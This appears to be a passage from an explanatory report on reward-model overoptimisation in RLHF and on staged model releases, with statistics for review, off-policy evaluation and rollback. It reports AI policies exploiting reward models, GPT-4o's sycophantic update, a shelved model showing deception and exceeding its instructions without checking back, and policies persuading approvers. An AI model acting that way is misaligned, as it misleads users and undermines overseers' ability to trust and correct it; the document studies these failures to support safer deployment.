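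A commenter on the post replied that the reward model only has to be accurate, on average, for the responses that the current policy writes, and doesn't have to withstand every possible exploit. When the policy finds an exploit, people rate the resulting responses poorly, and the next reward model stops rewarding them. Other exploits remain, but each round of feedback makes a little more optimisation safe. The developer releases the policy, not the reward model, so the reward model's errors on responses that no policy wrote do no harm. On this view, a fragile reward model mainly means that the developer needs more comparisons, and larger models seem to need fewer.

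Later evidence supports the commenter on cost. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) updated the reward model and policy continually as new choices arrived, and used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to request. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, they matched the results of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They predict, by extrapolation, that a million comparisons could match a billion.

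The reply in defence of the post was that the number of comparisons needed could still become too large to collect. Suppose a reward model can misjudge 20 features of a response, and each correction takes 25 comparisons. The total is 500 comparisons if the reward model learns about each feature separately, but about 26 million if every combination of features needs its own correction. Many other systems remain vulnerable after being trained on deliberately difficult examples, so it isn't obvious why the examples that turn up during RLHF should work better. Teaching a policy new abilities may also take far more optimisation than bringing out abilities it already has, and would then need far more feedback.

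Later feedback may also fail to remove exploits that the policy learns between rounds. Wolf and colleagues' results support this worry, since policies trained further from an overoptimised one failed to recover even with a retrained reward model. Gleave's post suggests periodically returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint and training it again with the current reward model. The reward model then only has to avoid rewarding the same exploit twice. If the retrained policy behaves very differently from the old one, the old one may have been exploiting an error.

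After each round, a developer can record how many new comparisons it takes to bring the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses back to a fixed level. If the number stays steady or falls, regular feedback is keeping up with changes in the policy. If it rises sharply from round to round, the developer should optimise less in each round or stop.

This measurement treats people's choices as correct, so it can't detect failures of human judgment. The commenter agreed that people must be able to resist being fooled, but considered that a separate problem. It is just as serious for a developer who relies on the cycle. If people prefer a persuasive false answer to a correct one 60% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry model the reward model will learn to score the false answer about 0.4 points higher, and more comparisons from the same people will only make that estimate more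 precise. AI assistance may help people judge, but Gleave points out that a policy could find answers that fool both the person and the assistant. The developer therefore needs to check some comparisons against known answers, or have experts examine them with much more time than the original labellers had.

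## Releasing the optimised policy in stages

Even a policy that did well in every test during training may behave differently once people depend on it. A developer can limit any resulting harm by releasing the policy in stages, to more people each time. Before each stage begins, the developer should set the conditions for continuing the release and for withdrawing the policy.

| Stage | Question | Measurement | Continue if | Withdraw if |
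|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Is the policy better than the model users have now? | Comparisons by an independent judge, and tests for known faults | It passes the rule written beforehand | It fails a test that can block release |
| Running beside the current model | Does it answer today's real prompts well? | Reviewed pairs of responses to the same prompts | It wins on the real mix of prompts | Reviewers confirm a serious new fault |
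| Small share of traffic | What happens when people use its answers? | Reviewed conversations, and a control group | Harms stay under the limit after enough reviews | Confirmed harms reach a number set in advance |
| Wider release | Do slow effects or new groups of users bring new problems? | Comparison over weeks with users kept on the old model | No group of users is worse off | Any group is clearly worse off |
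| Rollback | Can the developer undo the release quickly? | Time to notice a fault and time to restore the old model | A rehearsal meets the time limit | The rehearsal fails, in which case the release should stop until it works |

### Offline tests

Offline tests use stored prompts and involve no users. They can follow the same plan as the trial described earlier, except that they should compare the policy with the model users already have, because a policy can beat its base policy and still be worse than the current product.

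The developer also has to decide which tests can block a release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's blocking safety tests had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block a launch. A test used to track progress doesn't protect users if the developer can ignore a bad result.

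### Estimating a new policy's value from old logs

Developers usually have logs of past conversations, some with user ratings. Off-policy evaluation uses such logs to estimate how well a new policy would do without showing it to anyone. Each logged response counts in proportion to how much more likely the new policy P is to write it than the current policy Q was:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}$$

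where rᵢ is the rating of response yᵢ. If the current policy answers a question "yes" half the time and the new one would do so 90% of the time, a logged "yes" has a weight of 1.8 and a logged "no" a weight of 0.2. If users gave "yes" an average rating of 0.6 and "no" 0.9, the current policy is worth 0.75 and the new one only 0.63.

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns this kind of estimate into a lower bound that the new policy's true average exceeds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. A developer could refuse to release any policy whose lower bound is below the current model's average.

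A long response can have a very large weight, because the weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. The simplest lower bound subtracts a margin proportional to the largest possible weight. With 100,000 logged responses rated from 0 to 1, that margin would be 67, which makes the bound useless.

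Thomas and colleagues get a much smaller margin by capping large weighted rewards. Because the weights and ratings are never negative, a cap can only lower the estimate, so the lower bound remains valid. The margin then depends mostly on how much the capped values vary.

In a real response, some tokens become more likely and others less likely, so the extreme weight of 17,000 is very rare. The table assumes that the new policy is equally likely to raise or lower the probability of each token the current policy writes, by the same percentage. The last column divides 100,000 by the average squared weight, which gives the number of responses from the new policy that would be about as informative.

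| Change per token | KL divergence over 200 tokens (nats) | Largest possible weight | What 100,000 logged responses are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 17,000 | 61,000 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 190 million | 14,000 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 39 |
| 30% | 9.1 | 6 × 10²² | less than 1 |

With a 5% change and a cap of 20, the margin is only about 0.013, so the method works well for very light optimisation. The last row is close to the 10 nats that OpenAI's policies typically reached before quality fell. With the same cap, a policy in that row would have an estimated value of about 0.12 even if all its responses deserved the full rating of 1. A higher cap would raise the estimate but also widen the margin.

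Later methods reduce the problem in other settings more than in this one. Jiang and Li (2016) adapted a technique called doubly robust estimation to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, a model predicts the rating of each response, and the weighted logs correct the average prediction:

$$\hat V = \text{average}_{P}\,[\hat r(y)] \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\bigl(r_i - \hat r(y_i)\bigr)$$

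If the predictions are accurate, the correction is small and large weights do little harm. For a chatbot, though, the predictor is a reward model, and old logs can't correct its errors on responses that the current policy never produces.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Li, Tang and Zhou, 2018) instead replaces the long product with a ratio of how often the two policies reach each situation. This helps with a robot that can reach the same place by many routes. In text generation, however, the situation is everything written so far, which can arise in only one way, so the ratio equals the long product.

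Best-of-n is much easier to evaluate from logs. If the logged responses come from the base policy, a response at percentile u of the proxy reward has a weight of n uⁿ⁻¹, which never exceeds n, however long the text is. For best-of-16, 100,000 logged responses give about as precise an estimate as 12,000 responses from the new policy. The developer has to score more samples for the same prompt to find each response's percentile, but doesn't need users or new ratings to do so.

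### Running beside the current model

At the next stage, often called shadow deployment, the developer sends copies of live prompts to the new policy and stores its responses. Users still see only the current model's answers. Unlike stored test prompts, live prompts reflect what users currently ask and how often they ask it.

Because both models answer the same prompts, reviewers looking for new faults can skip pairs of responses that are practically identical, since any fault in those is already present in the current product. If 70% of 30,000 pairs are practically identical, reviewers need to read only the other 9,000.

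This stage reveals little about long conversations. The user's second message replies to the current model's answer, so the new policy never continues a conversation that it started. A policy that agrees with the user a little more at each turn may look normal in each response. If the policy is an agent, the developer also has to block or simulate its actions, and a simulated website may not react as a real one would.

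OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related test, a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of such a result depends on the number of flags. A fall from 200 to 100 would be 5.8 standard errors, but a fall from 10 to 5 would be only 1.3, which could easily be chance. A harm that occurs in one task in 10,000 would appear only about five times in 54,000 tasks.

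### A small share of traffic

The developer next gives the new policy to a small, randomly chosen group of users and keeps a similar group on the current model. Assigning users is better than assigning single conversations, because the effects of the two models can't be separated in someone who uses both.

A small release gives little evidence of safety unless people review its conversations. As in the trial before release, reviewers need to read about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 10,000. A product with a million conversations a day produces that many in three days from 1% of its traffic, and about three of them will contain the harm. But if reviewers read only 300 of the 30,000, the chance of finding one is 3%.

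Relying on complaints is even worse. If 2% of affected users report the problem, the developer can expect one report for every 500,000 conversations, and needs 1.5 million conversations for a 95% chance of receiving at least one. Users are also unlikely to report harms they enjoy or don't notice, such as flattery or a convincing false answer.

An automatic screen can make review far more efficient. Suppose that 100 in a million conversations are harmful, and that a classifier flags 1% of all conversations and catches 80% of the harmful ones. The 10,000 flagged conversations then include 80 harmful ones, or one in 125, so reading about 375 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a case. Reviewers should still read some unflagged conversations at random, since the classifier may miss a kind of harm that nobody trained it to recognise.

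One harmful conversation doesn't show that the new policy is worse than the old one, because the old one may cause the same harm. To detect a doubling in the rate of harmful conversations from one to two in 10,000, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, reviewers would need about 186,000 conversations from each policy. Few developers will read that many, so an absolute limit on harmful conversations is usually more practical.

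For example, a developer who will tolerate one moderate harm in 10,000 conversations could review 30,000 and withdraw the policy after seven confirmed cases. The developer would then have a 3% chance of withdrawing a policy that causes harm at exactly the tolerated rate, and a 79% chance of withdrawing one that causes harm at three times that rate. For severe harms, one confirmed case should be enough to pause the release, because a false alarm would only delay it.

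### Wider release and rollback

Each fault affects more people as the release grows. With a million conversations a day, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 affects one conversation a day at 1% of traffic, 25 at 25% and 100 at full release. Larger stages also include enough people from smaller groups, such as speakers of less common languages, to study how the policy affects them. Some effects appear only when many people use the policy. For example, if hundreds of applicants send an employer the same formulaic cover letter, the employer can no longer learn anything from it.

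The developer should keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old model for weeks after everyone else has moved to the new one. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a slow change in users' behaviour comes from the new model, the season or the news. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in a survey score, with the same test and power as above, each group needs about 4,900 respondents. If one user in 20 answers the survey, the developer must send it to about 99,000 people in each group.

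Rollback returns users to the old model. The number of harmful conversations before it takes effect is the daily traffic multiplied by the new policy's share of it, the rate of harm, and the days needed to notice and reverse the problem. If there are a million conversations a day, the new policy causes harm in one in 1,000 of its conversations, and the developer takes three days to notice and one to reverse the problem, there will be 4,000 harmful conversations at full release but 200 at a 5% share. To reverse quickly, the developer needs to keep the old model ready to run and practise the switch.

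After a rollback, the developer should keep the faulty policy's conversations as test cases but be careful about training on users' ratings of them. If users liked the faulty responses, training the next reward model on those ratings could lead it to give high scores to the same fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, shows how a policy can pass a live test and still be worse than its predecessor. The update, which OpenAI withdrew, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reports that, besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

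The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so the new signal had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

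A small calculation shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.5 points off a flattering response, while the ratings signal adds 1 point. If the developer gives the primary signal a weight of 0.6 and the ratings a weight of 0.4, the combined reward for flattery is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1, or 0.1 points. Training then encourages flattery, which it discouraged when the primary signal was used alone, although the primary signal is unchanged.

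OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good before release, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen users of the new model with users of the old one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these doubts because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

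The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was not independent of the reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses, and usage patterns. The update had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training should have raised approval whether or not the answers improved. For example, if the new responses are 0.2 points worse in quality but their flattery adds 0.6 points to users' immediate approval, users will prefer them 60% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula.

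Such a test can still show whether a reward model has predicted users' approval correctly. It uses new people and new prompts, so it can reveal overfitting and some kinds of overoptimisation. But it can't detect when users approve of something bad for them. For that, the developer needs a measure that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether the policy corrects a user's false statement, or the judgment of experts who have no stake in the conversation.

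A smaller first release would have exposed fewer people, but it would not by itself have changed the decision, because OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group with favourable results. How long the measurement lasts also matters. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the first of the two accounts, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help where people come to regret following bad advice, but someone who has grown dependent on a flattering assistant may remain satisfied with it.

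In its second account, OpenAI announced broader changes to its release process. It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release. It would also announce small updates and their known limitations. It had said little about this update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

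### Release gates in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its formal release gate for severe risks. It requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model with a High level of dangerous capability. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) said that this framework remained the foundation of its approach. The framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do, so a badly overoptimised model could stay below all of them.

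Over the summer, OpenAI placed more of its checks before release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, followed an incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment. The company said that it now required such evidence throughout training, and that it was also improving reward models to better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. It gave no numerical threshold for restarting the large run.

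OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to its own staff in stages. The model had to pass alignment tests and go through an initial period of restricted use before staff could use it more widely as a coding agent. The public release in September was staged too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations had access first, and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. OpenAI could notice an obvious fault in that time, but could not study how people change over months of use.

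Critics doubt how much the tests behind such gates can prove. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to broad claims about alignment based on counts of flags in everyday tasks. The objection is sound for behaviour that would appear only in unusual situations, but everyday tasks are the right sample for estimating how often a model will misbehave in ordinary coding work. After release, OpenAI itself added a caution to the system card, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

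On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. The case shows that a release gate can stop a finished model, but it is not evidence of overoptimisation, because Jain did not attribute the behaviour to a reward model.

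The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration. A safety case for a run that uses a learned reward could include the optimisation budget, the pilot's results and the rule for stopping.

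Governments may also ask for a staged release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns. This kind of staging controls who can misuse a model, but it provides only weak evidence about how the model will behave with ordinary users, because customers chosen for their trustworthiness may use it very differently from the public.

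### Slow, rare and irreversible harms

A stage can reveal only harms that occur, and that someone notices, before it ends. If people take six weeks to become dependent on an assistant, a one-week stage won't reveal this, even with millions of users. Developers can measure slow harms by comparing users of the new policy with the group kept on the old model, but by the time a difference appears, most users will have had the new policy for as long as the harm took to appear. For uses where slow harm is plausible, such as personal advice, a developer can recruit volunteers for a study lasting several months and widen access more slowly.

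A staged release can also miss harms because they are very rare. Suppose the policy will have a million conversations a day at full release. A harm that occurs once in 100 million conversations would then occur about every 100 days, but it would have only a 0.07% chance of appearing during a week at 1% of that traffic. If the harm is mild, the developer can wait for it to appear and then correct it. For a catastrophic harm, the developer has to rely on deliberate searches for failures before release and on safeguards that work even when the policy fails.

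Rolling back to the old model does not recover a deleted database or undo a decision someone made on bad advice. Some irreversible harms can also happen before any public release, while the developer is training the model or using it internally, so OpenAI applies safeguards to those activities too. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem in an internal run. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, but by then an agent that acts every ten seconds could have taken 360 actions.

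A developer releasing an agent can stage its permissions as well as its traffic. The policy might at first only read files, then make changes that staff can reverse, and finally take irreversible actions after a person approves each one. If 1% of 10,000 daily actions are irreversible, people would have 100 to approve each day, few enough to examine each one properly. The approver should see the action itself, such as the exact files to be deleted, because a policy trained to win approval may also have learned to describe its actions persuasively.
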